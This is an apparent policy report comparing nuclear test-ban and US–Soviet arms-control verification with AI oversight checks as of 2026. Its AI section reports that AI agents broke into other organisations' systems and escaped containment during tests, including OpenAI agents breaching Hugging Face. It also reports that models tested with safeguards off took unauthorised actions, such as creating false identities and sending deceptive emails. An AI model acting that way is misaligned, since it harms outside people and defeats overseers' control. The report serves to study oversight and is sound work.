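On 6 February Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date the United States had named. China denied the accusation, and its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February Floyd added that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test. CTBTO (2026) describes them as far below the 500-tonne level and says that nobody can determine their cause with confidence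 from these data alone.

An American official, Christopher Yeaw, was much more confident. IntelliNews (2026) reports that he had "virtually no doubt" that the magnitude 2.75 signal came from an underground explosion, and considered it completely inconsistent with an earthquake. A station in Kazakhstan, about 750 kilometres from China's old test site at Lop Nur, had recorded the signal.

Floyd's first statement referred to reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. By the rule above, an ordinary explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of only about 5 tonnes. The rule is unreliable for such small events, but the gap between 5 tonnes and hundreds is large. A fully decoupled explosion of nearly 400 tonnes could produce the same signal. The American claim therefore makes sense if China used a cavity, but the seismic record alone cannot show that it did. A small chemical explosion,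 for example in a mine, could also produce a signal of that size.

The United States has since tried to improve its own detection methods. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground. The experiment was meant to help detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links it to the accusation against China. Such experiments give seismologists known examples of muffled explosions, which are scarce.

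In this dispute, other governments could check the accusation against the network's data. The data ruled out an ordinary test of hundreds of tonnes or more, but not a muffled one. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", so uncertainty about very small explosions could help end a moratorium that has mostly held since the 1990s.

### Inspections that nobody can request

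Under the treaty, a state could ask for an on-site inspection of a doubtful event. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's future Executive Council approved, a team would search the area. No state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

The Commission has prepared for inspections anyway. It has trained about 240 people as stand-in inspectors and held full field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. A third took place in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, after Sri Lanka withdrew as host. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment. One team played the inspectors and others the inspected state. The inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres for planted evidence, and the exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars, according to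 Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

The exercises show that teams can do the work when the host cooperates, but not whether a state with something to hide would let them in, which was the problem in North Korea in 1993.

Delay also destroys some evidence. Inspectors would look for signs such as argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so an inspector who reached Lop Nur soon after June 2020 might have found some, but by 2026 it would all have gone. Debris deep in the rock would last much longer, but inspectors would have to know where to drill.

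By July 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it. Nine of the 44 ratifications required for the treaty to take force were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. The ninth was Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

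In Kommersant's interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Floyd confirmed that Russia is still a signatory and that its experts went to Namibia. Technical cooperation thus continued after a political break, much as the IAEA kept its expertise on Iran after losing access there. But cooperation of this kind requires little of Russia, which does not have to admit inspectors to its own test site.

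The American case is a better test of whether a working network persuades doubters. When the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, opponents argued, among other things, that nobody could verify it. The Commission had not yet certified any stations. It has since certified more than 300, and the network has detected every test that North Korea announced, yet the Senate has not voted again. Better verification weakened one objection, but opponents had others, such as wanting to keep the option of testing. The other holdouts also have concerns that better monitoring would not resolve. India and Pakistan, for example, each worry about the other's weapons.

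The early start may have reduced the pressure to ratify. A state that stays outside the treaty still receives the data, and others still expect it not to test, so it gives up little except the right to request inspections. Staying outside may benefit a nuclear power, because nobody can inspect its test site either. But the missing ratifications probably have more to do with rivalry between states and domestic politics than with the Commission's willingness to work with states that have not ratified. If it had refused, it would have lost stations and money, and there is little reason to think that the United States or China would have ratified as a result.

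States could do more before the treaty takes force. At a conference in 2005, arms-control groups proposed that nuclear powers adopt voluntary measures at their test sites to show that they were not conducting banned explosions. Some governments called the idea premature. The Arms Control Association was still urging such measures in October 2026. They would let outsiders see, for the first time, the places where remote monitoring is weakest. The nuclear powers have not agreed to them, despite two decades of successful remote monitoring.

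## From satellites to resident inspectors in United States–Soviet arms control

In 1988 the Soviet Union opened more than a hundred missile bases and plants, among its most secret sites, to American inspectors, and let some of them live beside a missile factory. There had been very little inspection before then, which is evidence against the idea that strong checks need a long period of weaker ones first.

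### Treaties that relied on satellites

The two agreements of 1972, one on missile defences and one freezing the number of missile launchers, relied entirely on national technical means. So did SALT II, a broader agreement that the two sides signed in 1979 and that never took effect.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, required little more of its parties. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. Each side would monitor the other from a distance, not interfere with the other's monitoring, and answer questions "as necessary". A companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. According to Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, its protocol already provided for measuring yields on site. But neither country ratified either treaty until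 1990.

Harahan (1993) writes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history, that the United States had proposed on-site inspection for more than thirty years. More than a decade of satellite monitoring between the United States and the Soviet Union had led to almost no on-site inspection.

### What changed before 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce nuclear and conventional forces. By accepting inspectors, he removed a standing American objection to agreements on such reductions.

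Verification advanced in two small steps in 1986. In May an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In September the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states adopted the Stockholm Document, which let states send teams of four officers to inspect large military exercises and barred the host from refusing. It limited how often states could use this right, and they carried out only five inspections in 1987, one of them American.

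Stockholm set a useful precedent, but its inspections covered troops on exercise, not missiles, and had been running for less than a year when Gorbachev and President Reagan signed a far more intrusive treaty. The change of policy in Moscow probably explains both agreements, and explains the treaty better than the Stockholm precedent does.

Even before Gorbachev, the Soviet Union did not reject all monitoring on its territory. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted within months. By then the United States had tightened its export controls in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it withheld the equipment. In *The Politics of Verification*, Van der Vink and Paine (1993) treat this as the United States backing away from its own proposal.

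### Inspectors at the factory gate

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total, within three years.

Verification under the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* (1987) started with data. Each side listed every such missile and launcher it had on 1 November 1987, then updated the list when the treaty took effect and every six months afterwards. It gave 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and reported each move within 48 hours of completing it. Missiles could be only at listed places or in transit between them, and transit could last at most 25 days. If an inspector found a missile anywhere else,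 that would be a violation regardless of what the missile was for.

From 1 July 1988, American teams of ten had 60 days to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five West European countries. Later teams watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice.

Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country for three to thirteen years. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

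The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles. Their job was harder because the treaty let each side make a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned missile, and Votkinsk was assembling such a missile, the long-range SS-25. The Americans wanted to use an imaging system called CargoScan to see inside closed railway wagons. Soviet officials objected, and the system began operating only after the two sides agreed on technical and operational changes, according to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website.

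When Reagan signed the treaty, the United States had no agency to carry out these inspections. He ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, less than six months before the first inspections. About 40 officers and other staff arrived in February, and the agency held practice inspections in the spring. It carried out 452 inspections, not counting its permanent presence at Votkinsk. By 1 June 1991 both countries had destroyed all the missiles, as Richter recounts in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

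This is a difficulty for the institutional part of the build-up claim, because a demanding inspection system began without an existing inspectorate. But the agency's first recruits included people with relevant experience, such as Russian linguists, former attachés in Moscow, officers from American missile units and people who had assisted at the INF talks. The two countries also inspected each other, so they did not have to set up an international body that both would trust.

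Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. That order is right, but it does little to explain the jump from satellites to inspectors in the INF Treaty. Satellites helped each side check the other's lists, but they had given neither side any practice in hosting inspectors.

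The next step, from the INF Treaty to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991, fits Baker's argument better. The On-Site Inspection Agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994 as new agreements added inspections, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. But the INF inspections were already strong, so they are evidence that one demanding system helps with the next, not that a weak one does.

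### Two explosions and two ways to measure them

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was still unratified in the 1980s, and by then the argument was about how to measure the yield of explosions. The American rule for converting seismic magnitude into yield came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Waves from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lose less energy, so a bomb there looks bigger than the same bomb in Nevada. Because of the same effect, the Nevada rule gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965.

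In 1977 American officials adopted a correction for this, but van der Vink and Paine say it was only about half as large as the data suggested. Some Soviet tests therefore seemed to break the limit, and through most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Officials also described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton test, this means that 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Seismologists could have reduced the random part of the error by combining different kinds of wave. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, then

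combined factor = K^(1/√n).

Three methods with a factor of 2 each would give about 1.5.

The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A faster wave means a larger explosion. The administration claimed the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The estimate still depends on the type of rock and exact distances. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

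At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the methods together on nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Technicians from both countries had been working together in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Each side was to use both the on-site method and distant seismometers to measure both explosions, and to share the data. The United States already favoured CORRTEX, its on-site method. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

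Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The first result embarrassed the Americans. The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

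The high readings did not mean that CORRTEX had failed, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton explosion could give a reading anywhere from about 108 to 182 kilotons. But the readings did not support the view that seismic methods were much worse. One explosion could not show which method was better, and outsiders had little other evidence because the United States refused to release the yield of the Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine say the Soviet Union had agreed to publication. The experiment was more useful to the two governments, since a Soviet test of known size helped to show how large the correction for Kazakhstan should be.

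The two countries wrote both methods into a new protocol in 1990. For a planned test above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave on site, use seismic stations inside the testing country, or do both. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could inspect conditions at the site. The protocol also guaranteed each side practice with the on-site method. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons a year in the first five years, the other could still use the method on two of its largest tests.

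The experiment and the protocol cleared the way for ratification, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the United States never used its new rights on a Soviet explosion.

This is the clearest nuclear case of a joint trial coming before agreed rules. Both sides tried a demanding method, saw what it required of them as hosts, and then agreed to it, so neither had to accept a weak rule in the hope of improving it. The multilateral seismic tests also came before a treaty, but for most of that time there were no negotiations for them to support.

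Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over accuracy was largely a way to put off a complete test ban. CORRTEX requires a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test, and years spent on it brought a complete ban no closer. Both had a stake in the argument. Paine worked for the group that had set up the stations in Kazakhstan, and van der Vink for a consortium of seismologists. But they also quote Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a ban who had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limits as virtues, because time spent on it made a complete ban easier to resist. A government can therefore use work on verification to avoid a stricter agreement.

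Some participants thought the personal contacts mattered most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Weapons scientists from the two countries then worked together for more than twenty years. Official enthusiasm did not last as long. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither marked the 30th, according to the same centre's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* (2018).

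### Scoring 31 agreements

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uppsala University, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. It came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
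| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. In their view, the United States and the Soviet Union got strong verification because they had the same incentive and ability to demand it from each other. They call this political symmetry.

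The scores combine six variables, and the researchers chose the weights. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights, at 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life cycle have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means have lower weights. This weighting may favour treaties in which the parties inspect each other over those with an international inspectorate. An online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

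Even with perfect weights, the scores could not show that symmetry causes strong verification, because they measure how agreements are designed and do not include symmetry as a variable. The top three agreements are also not independent cases, since each drew on earlier ones. The Iran deal came fourth although only Iran had to accept inspectors. The superpowers were already rough equals in 1972, when they agreed to rely on satellites alone. Symmetry may have made mutual inspection acceptable once both sides wanted it, but it cannot explain why they wanted it in 1987 and not before.

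### The end of New START

START I, which entered into force in 1994, had a 74-page inspection protocol and the most detailed verification system yet. The next treaty to take effect, in 2003, had no verification provisions of its own and relied on START I's. New START, signed in 2010, brought back explicit verification rules in a simpler form and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, whereas the 1972 agreement had counted only launchers. This was much closer to measuring what mattered, although the treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

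New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. This adds to the risk, raised by Mayhew and colleagues, that negotiating capacity will be lost. One of them, Nikolai Sokov, took part in the INF and START negotiations for the Soviet and later the Russian foreign ministry. Their centre in Vienna has tried to pass on some of this experience by bringing together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers for three days to practise negotiating how to verify the warheads themselves.

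In 1988 the United States assembled an inspection agency in under six months, and it could probably recruit and train inspectors quickly again. It would be harder to replace people who know which checks the other side will accept, because they learned much of that by negotiating.

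## What AI procedural checks let outsiders see in 2026

Nobody in AI has a job comparable to that of the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who worked for a rival government. Almost every check in place in December 2026 is either voluntary or applied by a government to companies doing business in its own territory.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the widest powers, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with it. California has a transparency law, SB 53, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has agreements with five developers, and in August the White House and leading companies agreed on a separate pre-release review of new models. Government AI institutes from several countries also test models together.

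| Check | Who checks | Evidence they can demand | Model tests and visits | Binding? | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, answers to questions, source code | Tests with access as deep as employees have; no stated right to visit offices | The Act is; the code is voluntary | Specialist staff, a 60-member scientific panel, a whistleblower channel |
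| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office and attorney general | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | None | Yes | A channel for incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's financial regulator | Much the same documents | None | From January 2027 | A dedicated office |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Tests before release, some with safeguards reduced | No | Testers with experience of more than 40 evaluations |
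| August 2026 review | Officials from several parts of government | Unpublished | Up to 30 days with a nearly finished model | No | No single responsible agency |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | The institutes taking part | Nothing | Tests of models they can already use | No | Shared testing methods |

### Powers the European Union gained in August

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Developers of the most advanced models must also tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Most of these developers have signed the code of practice, which sets out how to meet these requirements.

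For the first year the Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about their practices, but it could see a model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that EU regulators depended on such offers. Anthropic was less forthcoming about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had released only to selected organisations. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers started.

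Those powers started on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information and access to models for evaluation. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes dialogue as the preferred first tool.

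Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot learn what the tests contain. Under the 1971 model agreement, nuclear inspectors may routinely go only to points that the state has agreed on in advance, so on paper the AI Office starts with more freedom. However, the regulation does not list visits to a developer's offices among the kinds of access.

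In practice the AI Office has used much less than this. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if a developer has not provided enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. By late November the enforcement steps the AI Office had made public were requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

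OpenAI and Anthropic have since had to answer more questions. Over the summer, agents running on their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts, contributed questions.

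Within a few months, European regulators went from relying on what companies chose to send to requiring answers under threat of a fine. The weaker, voluntary stage explains only part of this change. EU legislators wrote the August 2026 date into the Act in 2024, before any compliance dialogues had taken place, so the stronger stage did not depend on the weaker one going well. The dialogues may have helped the AI Office ask better questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the AI Office was well prepared by August.

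Setting the date in advance also meant that no AI developer had to agree again in August 2026. This avoided the IAEA's problem with small quantities protocols, where each state had to accept the corrected text separately.

The Act's main gap is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The summer's break-ins happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says they raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think it does not, though the duty to notify the Commission begins while a model is still in development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has employee-level access to models on sale but much weaker rights over the newest ones. Inspectors at Tuwaitha were in a similar position,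 since they could enter some buildings but not the ones next door.

Even for released models, the AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three European organisations, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories say that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. One of the three organisations, Pour Demain, has also called the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

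The institutions are at least growing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the scientific panel, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford who supports model testing, and a secure tool that people who work with developers can use to report violations. The reporting tool could matter most, because an employee may know about something the company left out of its documents. Nuclear accounting gave the IAEA no such source inside Iraq's weapons programme.

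The EU has, however, delayed some of its AI rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, but it shows that a legislative majority can postpone dates already set in law.

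### State laws that produce documents

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must all report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on how they assessed each new frontier model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

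Under SB 53, officials can read what a developer writes and punish false statements, but they cannot test a model to check whether a statement is true. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a second source of information.

One of its less prominent duties covers internal use, the stage that the EU may have missed. The larger developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which can include models they never release. The state sees only the company's summary of its assessment.

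New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws offer some evidence about habits. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards before California required anything similar. Krawec expected some to report voluntarily to avoid regulation. If any did, they failed to avoid it in California and New York, where the voluntary practice gave legislators a ready model for binding rules. The laws mostly require documents that companies already knew how to produce. The main additions are reports on incidents and internal use.

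In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University writes that the state laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Hadfield helped devise a rival approach in which the government licenses private verifiers, so she has a stake in the criticism, but it fits what the statutes provide. Illinois appears to have gone further. Zhang (2026), writing on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes annual third-party audits as part of the American state approach to controlling development. An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises, which is a stronger check than reading the promises alone, though it would still be a procedural one.

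### American tests by agreement

The federal government has less legal authority than California but more access to the models. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that will allow it to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them.

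According to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026), developers may give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of it, and a user who gets around the refusal can use that capability. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI can therefore check some outcomes, within the limits of its tests.

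CAISI's history supports the institutional part of the build-up claim. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept it under a new name, with a new emphasis on competitiveness, and extended its agreements from two companies to five. JBizNews reports that alarm about Mythos prompted the extension. As with nuclear safeguards in the 1990s, a shock made governments willing to act, and an existing body with suitable staff and contracts made it easy to act quickly.

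The access could end just as quickly, because Congress has not given CAISI permanent authority and no statute obliges a developer to submit a model. Developers could withdraw it, as Iran withdrew the access it had granted provisionally. A company that wants government contracts has more reason to keep cooperating than Iran did, but it might still withhold the model it most wanted to release. CAISI also has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests.

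President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a second route. Officials would design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered". Developers could then offer those models for review. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

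The government reduced the early access it asked for while the order was being drafted. A May draft would have given it up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

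Companies accepted a detailed framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs its contents from people familiar with the talks and other press reports. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though one source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. By then they may have used it internally for months, and any problem with its training would be discovered late. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework.

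Under one reported provision, the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review. The environment would log every use, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. If the government enforces this, it will have some control over how a company uses a model internally, but only for 30 days.

The secrecy is a serious weakness if the review is meant to prepare for anything international. The IAEA keeps much of what it learns about particular plants confidential, but any government can read the model agreements and see what inspectors may do. Nobody outside the American review can learn how it works, copy it or judge whether a company passed. The framework also spreads the work over various officials, so it is less likely to leave an experienced team in place.

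A dispute in June showed what can happen when others cannot examine the evidence. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the government ordered the company to cut off access, citing national security. Anthropic denied that the technique at issue was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. Hadfield writes that the government had shown almost none of its evidence and that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. The government had the power to stop a release but lacked shared measurements like those the test-monitoring network gives every signatory.

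### Joint tests between friendly governments

The international network of AI institutes began work in November 2024 with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. China is not a member. The network's teams have run the same tests on the same models and compared results, first on general knowledge and safety, then in several languages, and in 2025 on agents that carry out tasks.

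The joint tests give members no rights over a developer, and much of the work has used open-weight models, which institutes can test without anyone's permission. The tests are valuable because they let institutes compare results, which can differ for the same model if the institutes word a question or set up a tool differently. The Group of Scientific Experts likewise worked out common ways to exchange seismic data long before negotiators needed them. Institutes that have already agreed on how to run a test could provide methods for a treaty. But the seismic group included Soviet scientists almost from the start, while the AI network so far links governments that mostly trust one another.

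Individual institutes can get much deeper access, but their testing has affected people outside the tests, a problem nuclear inspectors rarely have. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July with internet access and important safeguards turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring.

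Unlike an inspector weighing plutonium, someone who tests a model without its safeguards can cause the harm the test is meant to measure. Developers could refuse outside tests for this reason, and their objection would be reasonable unless the testers could contain the model at least as well as the developers can.

### Outsiders admitted after an incident

In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It examined the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To study how the agents reasoned and worked together, METR needed internal OpenAI records that no published safety framework or system card would have contained.

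METR had no legal right to those records. OpenAI let it in, and a private evaluator admitted this way can examine only what the company agrees to show. Hadfield says that METR and similar groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The findings may still be right, and a company has some interest in a credible account after a public failure, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the investigators never saw. By contrast, the IAEA could rely on an existing safeguards agreement when South Africa opened up to inspectors.

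The investigation is therefore better evidence of a new practice than of a new right for outsiders to investigate. The next company to have an incident will find it harder to argue that no outsider could handle such material, but it can still refuse an outside investigation or choose a friendlier investigator.

European officials are considering how to make such access more regular. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who would work inside a company for an extended period. It asks which logs and internal models they should see, who should judge their qualifications, and on what grounds a company could delay or black out part of their report. Nobody has a right to this access yet, and in one-off investigations companies and evaluators negotiate these terms privately.

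### What the United States and China have confirmed

After President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments had last formally discussed AI risks in May 2024. That meeting led later that year to a joint statement that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

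American officials proposed the notification system for AI incidents in September, before President Xi visited Washington. The two governments described the outcome of the visit differently, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both accounts. The White House said they had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to the Chinese account, the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent misuse, and AI must stay under human control. The quoted Chinese passage does not mention a channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

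Neither the dialogue nor the channel gives either country a right to check the other. Lonergan says they have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make an accidental conflict less likely. Even the most basic procedural check would go further, because it would require a government to show that a developer had run a test.

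Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding mutual commitments are probably out of reach for now and sees a more modest use for the talks. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese assurance that developers are testing for some danger, but they can ask detailed questions to learn whether the other side has thought seriously about it. The answers are useful for judging competence, but officials can learn much less from them about what a particular laboratory has recently done.

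China could in principle supply better evidence, because its regulators already require companies to register models and submit them to tests. But many of these rules began as controls on online information, so the results might not address American concerns about safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours mutual exchange on incident reports and evaluation methods, but wrote in May that China would reject assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

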